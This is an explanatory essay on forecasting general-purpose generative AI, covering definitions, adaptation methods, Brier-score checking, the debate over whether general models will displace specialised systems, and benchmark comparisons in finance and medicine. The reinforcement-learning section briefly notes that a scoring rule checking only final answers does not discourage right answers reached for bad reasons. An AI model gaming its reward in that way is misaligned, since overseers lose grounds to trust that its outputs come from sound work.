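# Forecasting the Development and Effects of General-Purpose Generative AI

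## What is being forecast: general-purpose models, their adaptation, and how a forecast is checked

General-purpose AI models are machine-learning models that a developer trains once on broad data and that other people then use for tasks nobody chose in advance. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before these models, a company usually needed separate systems to translate contracts, filter spam and read X-rays. Three judgements about the newer models are common: that they will displace single-task systems, that the pace of their improvement is hard to predict, and that their effects are even harder to predict. "General-purpose", "displace" and "hard to predict" need definitions before anyone can tell whether the evidence supports these judgements.

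### From broad data to a general-purpose model

A generative model produces new content, such as text, computer code, images or robot actions. Many older AI systems return only a score or a label, for instance the probability that a card payment is fraudulent.

Pre-training is the first and most general stage in building such a model, before anyone has chosen a particular use. Roughly, the training program gives a language model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) to make that word more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next word; researchers call this self-supervision.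 The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can spread that cost over many uses, which is the core of the economic case for general models.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University gave the standard academic definition in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They coined the term "foundation model" for any model trained on "broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. They rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it hides how unfinished these models are and how much adaptation they need. EU lawmakers chose "general-purpose AI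 model" instead. Point 63 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* requires such a model to show "significant generality" and to perform competently "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its provider puts it on the market. *Recital 99* gives large generative models as a typical example.

The two definitions overlap, but Bommasani and colleagues define a model by how it was trained and what others can adapt it to do, whereas the Act defines it by what it can do. Bommasani and colleagues count BERT, a language model from 2018, as a foundation model. It was trained to fill in missing words and works poorly as a chatbot, and people mostly fine-tune it to sort or tag text. The rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and whether its training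 compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it) exceeds 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, also treats BERT's much newer successor, ModernBERT, as general-purpose, but that model has only 149 million parameters (weights) and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (word pieces). On the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the threshold.

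The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP meets the compute threshold but falls outside the definition if transcription is the only task it does well. The wider sense of the term is more useful for forecasting which kind of system will prevail. In that sense, a general-purpose model is a pre-trained model that can do many distinct tasks, directly or after adaptation. A specialised system is one that its makers designed or trained for one task or one narrow field.

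### Adapting one model to one task

Adaptation covers anything that fits a general-purpose model to a task, such as sorting customer complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, collects complaints about banks and lenders, and someone has to sort them by subject, such as credit cards or mortgages. In *Think Before You Classify*, Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025) gave this job to 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, without first training them on complaints. They used 1,000 complaints, 200 from each of five classes.

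Their method was prompting, in which the user sends the model the complaint with an instruction in ordinary language, and the model returns a class without any change to its weights. A bank could start the same day, and could add a sixth class by editing a sentence in the prompt. It could also include a few solved examples, which is called "few-shot" prompting ("zero-shot" prompting includes none). *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding examples chosen for their relevance improved on instructions alone. Prompting adds overhead at the time of use, because the instructions and examples are sent with every complaint. Roumeliotis and colleagues tried writing their prompt in XML, a markup format, but switched to a more compact format because XML made each request longer and more expensive. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification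 inference* (2025) attributes part of the higher energy use of large models to this kind of overhead.

In fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on a smaller set of worked cases, here complaints that people have already sorted. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's weights. Somebody has to sort those complaints by hand first, and redo some of the sorting whenever the classes change. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on GPT-4o with a closely related task. They used 5,072 answers from a German survey panel to the question of why people take part, which two researchers had coded into 22 categories. They tried instructions alone, instructions with a definition of each category, instructions with one example per category, and fine-tuning. Only the fine-tuned model performed satisfactorily. Without fine-tuning, the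 errors were also uneven across categories, which distorted the overall picture of why people take part; a bank in the same position would miscount how many of its complaints concern mortgages. The finding rests on one fine-tuned model, because the team did not fine-tune the two open models in their comparison, Llama and Mistral. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model on other tasks, which a test on a single task cannot show.

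Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scored attempts instead of worked answers. The model proposes a class, perhaps after writing out intermediate steps. A scoring rule rewards the output if the class is right, and training makes rewarded outputs more probable. This requires many attempts per complaint, and therefore more computing. It also requires a scoring rule that captures what the bank wants. A rule that checks only the final class does not discourage right answers reached for bad reasons. *Trustworthiness-as-Reward*, by Zhao, Shen and Pan, reports significant gains in text classification from reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model today.

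Developers can give a model tools by building software around it, without changing its weights. The model can then look up the customer's account, search earlier complaints or open a case in the bank's own system. This requires engineering work from the bank and introduces new kinds of failure, since a wrong label can now lead to a wrong action. In return, the system handles complaints instead of only sorting them.

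Developers combine these methods and do much of the adaptation before customers get the model. For example, OpenAI has already applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the version of GPT-4o that a bank rents. Bengio and colleagues find that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. A forecast based only on the size of pre-training runs will therefore miss some of the progress.

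### Neighbouring terms and hard cases

Economists use the term general-purpose *technology* for one that spreads across most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. The term describes a technology's role in the economy, so a general-purpose model isn't necessarily part of a general-purpose technology. It could do a thousand tasks in the laboratory and still have little commercial use. Whether it becomes part of one depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, which has often been slow.

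Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. This is a much higher standard than for a general-purpose model, which only has to perform a wide range of tasks and may be very bad at others. There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a UK government paper that draws on conversations with more than 50 experts in 2023, reports that they disagreed about which capabilities would qualify, and concludes that people will probably dispute whether any given system is AGI.

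A model that serves many people in one field is harder to classify. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, and biologists use it for many kinds of projects. Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose because models trained to predict protein structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design new peptides. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise. AlphaFold generates neither language nor pictures, and the nearest worked example, a model of weather patterns or physical systems, falls outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The classification should depend on the variety of a model's tasks rather than the number of its users, since a tool with a single purpose can have many users. AlphaFold's several tasks all lie within molecular biology, so it is more natural to call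 it a specialised system that is versatile within its field. The choice should be made before the result is known, because a success for AlphaFold supports the forecast of displacement if the model counts as general and undermines it if the model counts as specialised.

A legal assistant made by fine-tuning a general-purpose model on case law is still a general-purpose model. Like AlphaFold, it is sold for use in one field, but it keeps most of the general abilities it had before fine-tuning. European regulators take a similar view. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few firms will do. LegalBERT, which Meher describes as pre-trained from scratch on legal text, is a specialised model. The distinction depends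 on whether a model was specialised during pre-training or afterwards. It is less clear when developers continue a general model's pre-training on text from one field. Meher reports that this captures much of the benefit of a purpose-built model at a fraction of the cost.

### Kind, pace and effects

People often confuse three kinds of forecast that require different evidence, but the complaints desk makes them easy to distinguish. The first is about whether the bank will be using a prompted general-purpose model, a fine-tuned one, or a classifier built only for complaints in three years. The second is about how fast the error rate or the cost per complaint will fall. The third is about what will change as a result, such as whether customers get answers sooner, whether the bank employs fewer clerks, or whether people complain more because complaining has become easier.

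Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Error rates could halve while the bank keeps sorting by hand for legal reasons. The bank could choose a cheap specialised classifier, and the clerks could still lose their jobs. The usual evidence for pace is a series of scores over time on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Comparisons between systems provide evidence about which kind will prevail. Effects show up in data on employment, prices and output, and they depend on much that no benchmark measures. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* lists organisational culture, regulation and public acceptance among the factors that quantitative forecasts of AI tend to leave out.

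### Four readings of "dominate"

The claim that general-purpose models will dominate has at least four readings, and it can be true on one and false on another.

As a claim about research, it means that most new work starts from such models. This was already true for language in 2021, when Bommasani and colleagues wrote that almost all leading systems were adaptations of a few foundation models.

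A forecast that general-purpose models will dominate AI would be easy to satisfy and not very informative if dominance meant share of training compute. A leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while Meher says that a researcher with a laptop can build a working text classifier in a weekend. General-purpose models could therefore use nearly all the world's training compute even if thousands of small classifiers did most of the classification.

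Revenue has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out systems that nobody sells. A bank's in-house fraud detector earns no licence fees, however much the bank uses it. Revenue is also hard to attribute, because the legal assistant's subscription fees could count as income for a specialised product or for the general-purpose model underneath.

The last reading concerns best results, and here the answer can depend on small details of the test. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, compared methods for sorting Turkish product reviews into negative, neutral and positive. Fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a Turkish relative of BERT, beat every prompted large language model. Several of the large models came much closer when the task was only to tell positive from negative, because their errors came from a tendency to label neutral reviews as one or the other. The result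 is evidence against prompting, but much weaker evidence against general-purpose models in the wide sense, because BERTurk is itself a pre-trained model that people adapt to many tasks. Meher's own comparison is clearer evidence against the general approach. On reports of terrorist attacks, ConfliBERT, a model pre-trained on texts about conflict, reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for a fine-tuned ModernBERT. Nearly all of that gap came from rare kinds of attack that make up under 2% of cases, and the two models performed almost equally well on bombings and kidnappings.

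General-purpose models dominated research on language, but they did not give the best results on reports of terrorism.

### Checking a forecast

For anyone to be able to check a forecast, it needs a date and a rule, written down beforehand, for deciding whether the event has happened. This rule is called the resolution criterion. The lead time is the time between when the forecast is made and the date it is about, and a short-term forecast has a lead time of up to about five years. "AI will soon sort complaints better than specialised software" can't be checked because it gives no date and no rule for deciding what counts as better. A checkable version is "On 31 December 2027 a general-purpose model without fine-tuning will have the highest published accuracy on this set of 1,000 complaints", provided the forecaster also names the set and says who decides in a dispute.

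The choice of test set can determine whether a forecast comes true. In the collection from which Roumeliotis and colleagues drew their sample, 56% of complaints concern credit reporting. A program that always answers "credit reporting", without looking at the text, would score 56% on that collection and 20% on their balanced sample. A forecast of "over 50% accuracy" for this program would therefore be correct on the full collection and wrong on the sample.

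Most useful forecasts include a probability, and a single outcome cannot show whether that probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, that is little evidence that the forecast was wrong. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

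Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, because someone who knows only the average can achieve it. The Brier score asks for more. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions of the form "will a prompted general-purpose model hold the best result on this benchmark by the end of 2027?", and three of the ten turn out yes. Ana says 30% every time. Ben says 60% for five benchmarks, including the three that turn out yes, and 0% for the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated. Ana's squared gaps are 0.49 for each of the three yes outcomes and 0.09 for each of the seven no outcomes, so her total is 2.10 and her score is 0.21. Ben's are 0.16 three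 times, 0.36 twice and zero five times, so his total is 1.20 and his score is 0.12. Ben's score is better because he could partly tell which benchmarks would turn out yes. If he had said 50% every time, he would have scored 0.25.

Ten questions are too few to rule out luck, and Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. Within one set, though, we can use the scores to define "hard to predict" in a way that can be tested. An outcome was hard to predict at a given lead time if well-informed forecasters scored no better than Ana, who knew only how often such things happen.

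## The argument that general-purpose models will displace specialised systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents a well-argued alternative to the forecast that general-purpose models will displace specialised systems. Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each built around a task such as translation or driving, and called this model "comprehensive AI services". Because one of the services would be developing new ones, together they could do whatever a general intelligence could without any single component needing every skill.

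Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to be developed as separate specialised systems, partly because people divide work in this way. A chemical company employs chemists and accountants, and little of what a chemist knows helps with accounting, so the two can train separately and at the same time. Engineers were already building machines like this. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, combines separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default", and thought it would be surprising if a single network design turned out to be best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French.

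OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 a month later. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, revisited Drexler's model and concluded that it neglected foundation models. He had read Drexler as describing companies that train a new model from scratch for every task, with only as much computing as the task requires, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. That approach made sense in 2018, when training was cheap, but it is wasteful if adequate performance takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Barnett expected companies to train one model on broad data and then adapt it to each task at a small fraction of the cost. Drexler conceded part of this in the same year, saying that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services and that language models showed a single technology could translate, summarise and write code.

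Barnett's correction contains about half of the case for displacement. The full case has four premises:

1. What a model learns from broad data carries over to new tasks.
2. One large outlay on training therefore serves every task, and each further task costs little.
3. General methods that absorb more computing power overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of a task.
4. Returns to scale are predictable enough to attract investment, which pays for the next general-purpose model.

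If all four hold, a specialised system has to compete with a general-purpose model whose costs are spread across thousands of other uses, and which keeps improving without any effort from the people who work on the task.

### What carries over

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models could make recommendations without being trained for the task. Shops and streaming services normally use specialised algorithms for this. Larger models did better, with minimal effort from the researchers and very little recommendation data. However, the models became only simple recommendation systems, and the result gives shops no reason to replace the systems they already have.

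Transfer also helps people who build specialised systems. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* traces the idea to the 1980s and 1990s, but developers can now start from a large pre-trained model, which makes a specialised system quicker to build and perhaps cheaper. We can therefore infer more from transfer about how developers will build future systems than about how general those systems will be when they reach customers.

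Drexler accepted that learning can transfer, noting that wide knowledge of the world can improve translation. But he doubted that one system could usefully cover all human knowledge, and he expected diminishing returns from the attempt. He may have underestimated how much of that knowledge is recorded in a common medium, text. A model trained on text can learn from both chemists and accountants, even though they have little to teach each other.

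General-purpose models have less knowledge to transfer to a specialised task when that knowledge isn't in public text. Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia (2023), in *Does one large model rule them all?*, give the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, whose most advanced methods only a few experts understand. Firms with such secrets, or with valuable private datasets, are unlikely to share them with an outside developer, so Raghu and colleagues expect them to build their own systems. But a firm can keep its data in-house and still start from a general-purpose model if a developer publishes one that the firm can run on its own machines. This makes the objection weak against general-purpose models that firms adapt, though it remains a good one against models used without adaptation.

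### Sharing the cost of training

Barnett illustrated the saving with a hypothetical example. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately, whether the task is translating, stacking boxes or driving. The alternative is to spend $999 billion once on a general-purpose model and then $1 billion on adapting it to each task. In billions of dollars, the cost of automating *n* tasks is

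$$C_{\text{separate}} = 1000\,n \qquad\qquad C_{\text{shared}} = 999 + n$$

For one task, a specialised system and a shared model cost the same. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate systems and $1.009 trillion with a shared model. An eleventh task adds $1 trillion if it needs its own system, but only $1 billion if it uses the shared model.

Drexler had made a related point about self-driving cars. A manufacturer that pools the experience of *N* cars can spread the cost of training over all of them, so the cost per car falls in proportion to 1/*N*. Barnett's argument spreads the cost over different jobs rather than many copies doing the same job, so it works only if learning transfers between jobs.

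The example also assumes that a specialised system costs as much to build as the general model and its adaptation combined. If a specialised system cost $10 billion, the general model would not break even until the 111th task. Many specialised systems cost less than that. A bank that needs only a simple text classifier of the kind Meher describes, for example, has hardly any training cost to share with other users.

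However, the developer has already paid to build the general model, so the bank doesn't have to. It pays for each call instead. A buyer therefore compares the cost of building and running a specialised system with the cost of adapting and running a general model. Barnett accepted that general models are more expensive to run, and gave this as the reason specialised versions would continue to exist.

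Some purely illustrative figures show when that matters. Suppose a specialist costs $900,000 more to build than an adaptation, and each call costs 0.1 cents on the specialist and 1 cent on the general model. The specialist saves 0.9 cents, or $0.009, a call. The number of calls it needs to recover its extra cost is

$$N = \frac{900{,}000}{0.009} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

A service with a million calls a day recovers the cost of building a specialised system in 100 days, after 100 million calls, and saves money on every call after that. A complaints desk that handles 10,000 complaints a day needs 27 years, by which time it will have replaced both systems. Falling prices make the building cost harder to recover. If both systems' costs per call halve, the saving per call also halves, and the specialised system needs 200 million calls to break even.

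A tenfold gap in running costs is plausible. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. This estimate doesn't measure the price paid, and they acknowledge costs that such figures often omit. A specialised model's servers are harder to keep busy, since a general model can fill its quiet periods with other customers' work. The company also has to hire people to maintain those servers. They think the economics will probably favour small models but admit that the question is still open.

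Specialised models make financial sense for tasks that are frequent and stable, but some valuable tasks are rare. Reviewing a merger contract is worth a great deal of money but happens rarely, so a law firm would struggle to recover the cost of a purpose-built model through cheaper calls. To justify that cost, the model would have to do the review better than a general-purpose one.

### What the bitter lesson covers

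Many people who expect general-purpose models to displace specialised systems cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while and then stops helping, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they work as though the available computing power were fixed, when it grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

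Chess is his first example. Many researchers had tried to encode what people understand about the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, a program succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In the 1970s, DARPA, a US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Statistical models that did much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

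General methods won in these cases, but the systems that used them were specialised. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the speech recognisers could only recognise speech. Sutton's history is good evidence that learning and search beat hand-coding, but it doesn't show whether one model trained on everything will beat a model trained for a single task with the same methods and just as much computing. ConfliBERT, the specialised model for reports of terrorism, contains no hand-written theory of conflict, so its design is as consistent with Sutton's advice as GPT-4o's.

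The step from general methods to general models depends on a further claim about data. A method that improves with more computing usually needs more data as well. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve. Most single tasks run short of examples quickly. A bank, for example, receives a limited number of complaints. Broad data lets a developer keep using more computing after the task's own data has run out.

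If this is right, scale favours general-purpose models most strongly where task data is scarce. Go is different because a program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, and the same may be true of other tasks with a good simulator or an easy way to check answers. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) raises a similar question, accepting that scale has kept succeeding but asking for what range of problems.

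Language models also fit poorly with the end of Sutton's essay, where he asks for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on human writing starts with a large store of what people have already discovered. The essay therefore supports today's language models less strongly than its popularity suggests.

### Why investment follows

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Before a training run, a developer can use it to estimate roughly how much better the model will be. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this "de-risks" investment because a known sum buys a fairly predictable improvement, which is unusual in research. Prestige adds to the incentive. Within about two years of OpenAI announcing GPT-3 in 2020, developers in the US, Britain, China, Israel and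 South Korea had announced models of similar scale.

However, the formula predicts average error, not the revenue that investors want. Ganguli and colleagues concede that nobody can say in advance which search queries a new model will improve or which applications will succeed. They reply that the average is enough for a search company because it earns money across all queries. This argument is weaker for a buyer who wants a model for a single task, since gains on other tasks would not make up for poor performance on that one.

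The cycle could also stop. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* names four possible causes: a shortage of compute even at the leading developers, a plateau in the scaling laws, a shortage of high-quality data, and slower or lower adoption than developers expected. Any of these would make the next general model harder to finance, but existing models would keep their advantage.

Investment may favour general models even where they are the worse choice. Belcak and colleagues cite an estimate of $57 billion for investment in the cloud infrastructure that hosts large general-purpose models, and they list this commitment among the reasons developers still use such models for simple jobs. If they are right, general models owe their position partly to a head start, which makes them more likely to prevail but is not evidence that they are better.

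### The most valuable work

Raghu and colleagues accept that general models are remarkably capable but expect specialised systems to dominate the most valuable work. They imagine ranking every job that AI could do by its value. At the top are a few clearly defined jobs with a large market or many users, such as coding assistance and search. Below them is a long tail of smaller, less clearly specified jobs, such as sorting requests to a customer-support bot, where they expect general models to dominate. Many people would guess nearly the reverse, since the most advanced abilities seem to come from general models.

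Their main reason is that even a small improvement in quality is worth paying for in a valuable job, and the errors that remain are often specific to that job. In their example, OpenAI releases a future version of GPT with abilities that are useful for driving. A self-driving car company cannot replace its whole system at once, so it adds the new model as one component. Engineers find weaknesses in testing and fix them with solutions specific to driving, and a purpose-built component may eventually replace the model. User feedback is another reason to specialise, because a company can act on it more easily when it controls every part of the system.

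But while the engineers are fixing weaknesses, the developer is training its next general model, which may not have them. Sutton's history suggests that this will happen over a long enough period. Forecasting which kind of system will prevail therefore depends partly on forecasting whether specialists can repair faults faster than new general models remove them.

Part of the disagreement is about what "specialised" means. For Raghu and colleagues, specialisation can be as simple as tuning a model on data from one job. Such a model, like the legal assistant built on case law, still counts as general-purpose. Coding assistants, one of their own examples of valuable work, are specialised products, but the best-known ones run on general-purpose language models. They are a success for the prediction if we count products, but a failure if we count the underlying models.

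### Small models in agents

Belcak and colleagues, who work mainly at the chip maker Nvidia, argue against using large general models for routine work in agents, which are systems that carry out a job in several steps and use other software along the way. An agent that books business travel might call a language model to work out what an employee wants, again to find a date in an email, and again to fill in a form in the format that the airline's software requires. These tasks need very little of a large model's knowledge. A model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, fine-tuned to produce the required format, should be cheaper and make fewer formatting errors. They would keep large models for open-ended conversation and general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends much the same arrangement, with small models as the default and large ones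 for the hardest cases.

The obvious reply, based on scaling laws, is that a larger model of the same generation will do better on any language task, however narrow. Belcak and colleagues answer that studies of scaling leave out fine-tuning, which takes little computing for a small model, and that a small model can do more computing per answer on the same budget. They add that agents break complicated problems into pieces so simple that deeper understanding helps little. This last point assumes that something has divided the problem well, and in their own sketch of an agent, a large model may do the dividing.

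Their evidence that small models are good enough comes largely from the developers of those models. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, for example, have at most 1.7 billion parameters and reportedly match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. This comparison shows how quickly the model size needed for a given level of ability is falling, but it is weaker evidence of whether small models can keep up with large models released at the same time.

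A small model can still be general-purpose in the wide sense, as SmolLM2 and BERT are. The method that Belcak and colleagues propose for replacing large models relies on general-purpose models throughout. A company builds its agent on a large model and records the calls. It removes personal data, groups similar requests, and collects perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Then it fine-tunes a small model for each group, in some cases by training it to imitate the large model's answers. If companies did this everywhere, small models would displace large ones from most routine calls, but nearly all of the systems would still be adapted general-purpose models.

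### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks the industry has bet on the wrong kind of general model. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are useful and have a market, but that they will not lead to human-level intelligence. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said hundreds of billions of dollars depend on the belief that they will, and called that belief "complete BS".

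He gives a technical reason in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, which is that a language model turns its input into an output with a fixed number of computations, even though a hard problem may need more work than an easy one. He wants developers to build "world models" instead, which learn from video, audio, scientific data and other noisy inputs, and predict how the world will change after an action. A system with such a model could compare the likely results of several actions and plan.

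The point about fixed computation is somewhat weaker now that many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, because they can do more computing on harder problems. LeCun has also made a weaker claim. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs". Developers already do more than that, with reinforcement learning and tools, so this claim could be true even if language models reached human level. LeCun has a stake in the answer, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. Gamble's interview identifies AMI Labs as a portfolio company of the investment firm Zetta.

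Even if he is right, specialised systems gain little. Language models could displace specialised text classifiers without reaching human-level intelligence, because tasks such as sorting complaints don't require it. World models would also learn from broad data and serve many purposes, so they would be general-purpose models too. His forecast, if correct, could hurt companies that have staked their future on language models, and it would contradict predictions that today's leading models will prevail.

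### Specialised products, general ancestors

These arguments point to a mixed outcome, in which customers use many different specialised products derived from a few general-purpose models. Drexler was right about much of what can be seen from outside the models. Companies do sell services for particular tasks, and engineers do build agents from several components. He also anticipated the division of labour inside a model. In 2019 he cited a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks, which had come to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning those roles. Developers have since used the same design in large language models, where the experts are parts of one general system.

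But the original disagreement was about whether companies would build a separate system for each task or adapt a shared one. The mixed outcome shows Barnett was right about that. He predicted that developers would train a general model, adapt it to a task, and then compress it as far as the task allowed. Translation might need only a small model, while a chief executive's job might need the most general model available.

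One version of the mixed outcome supports Drexler's view. A bank could use a large model to label 100,000 complaints and then train a small classifier on them from scratch. The classifier would be a specialised system, although it learned from a general one. If most companies did this, general-purpose models would have displaced the people who used to label the data, but specialised systems would still be doing the work. As with AlphaFold, a forecast of displacement should specify in advance whether such a system counts as specialised.

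### Concentration among developers

If one investment serves every task, only companies that can afford it will make it. Barnett expected a handful of firms to supply the best general models, and thought that a developer whose models trailed the leader's by a factor of 100 in scale would have effectively no market. The cost of entry has risen. Ganguli and colleagues note that a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the largest AI models of the early 2010s, on a single desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train, and a leading system today costs hundreds of millions. Universities had already fallen behind when Ganguli and colleagues wrote, as the largest language models that anyone could download for free were 10 to 100 times smaller than those in industry.

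High costs don't guarantee that the leaders can keep their position. Raghu and colleagues describe a contest between usefulness and efficiency. Efficiency improves as researchers publish their methods, hardware gets cheaper, and other developers learn to reproduce an expensive model for much less. They expected the best models to become commodities if costs stayed at their 2023 level, or if costs rose tenfold and usefulness did not keep up. They expected a few very expensive models to remain out of reach only if usefulness rose in proportion to cost. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* reports that most of its experts thought in 2023 that open models would not catch up with those of the leading companies, though Meta, which had the money to compete, was giving its models away.

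SmolLM2 suggests that Barnett's claim about the market is too strong. If small models can match the large ones of two years earlier, a developer far behind the leader can still sell to the many customers who would have been content with an older model, probably including the complaints desk. Market concentration should be greatest for the hardest tasks and much weaker for routine ones, where a leader has to keep spending to stay ahead of cheaper models that match its earlier ones.

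Concentration can also spread errors, because products built on the same model can inherit its faults. An unnoticed bias may turn up in a bank, a hospital and a school at once. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* mentions this danger, but adds that a market with a few closed models may give criminals fewer opportunities for misuse. Barnett likewise thought that a small number of developers would be easier to control. Regulators will learn little about concentration from counting products, because a thousand competing products may depend on the same three or four models.

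## General-purpose models against specialised systems: the test results

In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. About half of the training text came from finance. Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared it with OpenAI's general-purpose models on questions that require arithmetic on company accounts, such as how fast profits grew. On one set of 421 questions, with no solved examples in the prompt, BloombergGPT answered 43.41% correctly, ChatGPT 59.86%, and GPT-4 more than either.

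Part of such a gap can come from the prompt. On a second set of financial questions, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 48.56% to 63.87% when the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning. That gain is almost as large as ChatGPT's lead over BloombergGPT on the first set. Bloomberg never released its model, so outsiders can't test it with better prompts. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models with much stronger ones. The 2023 BloombergGPT compares even less well with these, but a bank that built a financial model today would also start from a stronger base.

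### Medicine

Google's Med-PaLM 2 was harder to beat, because Google had made it by fine-tuning a strong general model on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to beat it using GPT-4 with better prompts. Their main test, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 with five fixed examples in its prompt scored 81.4%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

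They then developed a method called Medprompt. For each exam question, a program finds the five most similar training questions for which GPT-4 has already written out reasoning that led to the correct answer. The program gives GPT-4 these worked examples, and GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time. Its most frequent answer becomes the final one. This raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2%. Across nine medical datasets, GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight and tied on one, although its lead on one of the eight was one question out of 500.

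So GPT-4 scored lower than the medical model until it was adapted, and then scored higher. The adaptation was inexpensive because it changed no weights and needed no doctors to write examples. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, set aside a fifth of each dataset while they developed the method. GPT-4 did slightly better on that fifth than on the rest, so they probably had not fitted their prompts to the test. But this can't show whether the questions were in GPT-4's pre-training data. A separate check found no sign of memorisation, though Nori and colleagues accept that such checks cannot rule it out.

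GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 also had different base models, so the test doesn't show whether medical training had helped Med-PaLM 2. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by comparing seven medical language models with the base models they were built from, so that each pair differed only in further pre-training on medical text. Jeong and colleagues also searched for the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and examples. With three examples in the prompt, the medical version did significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest.

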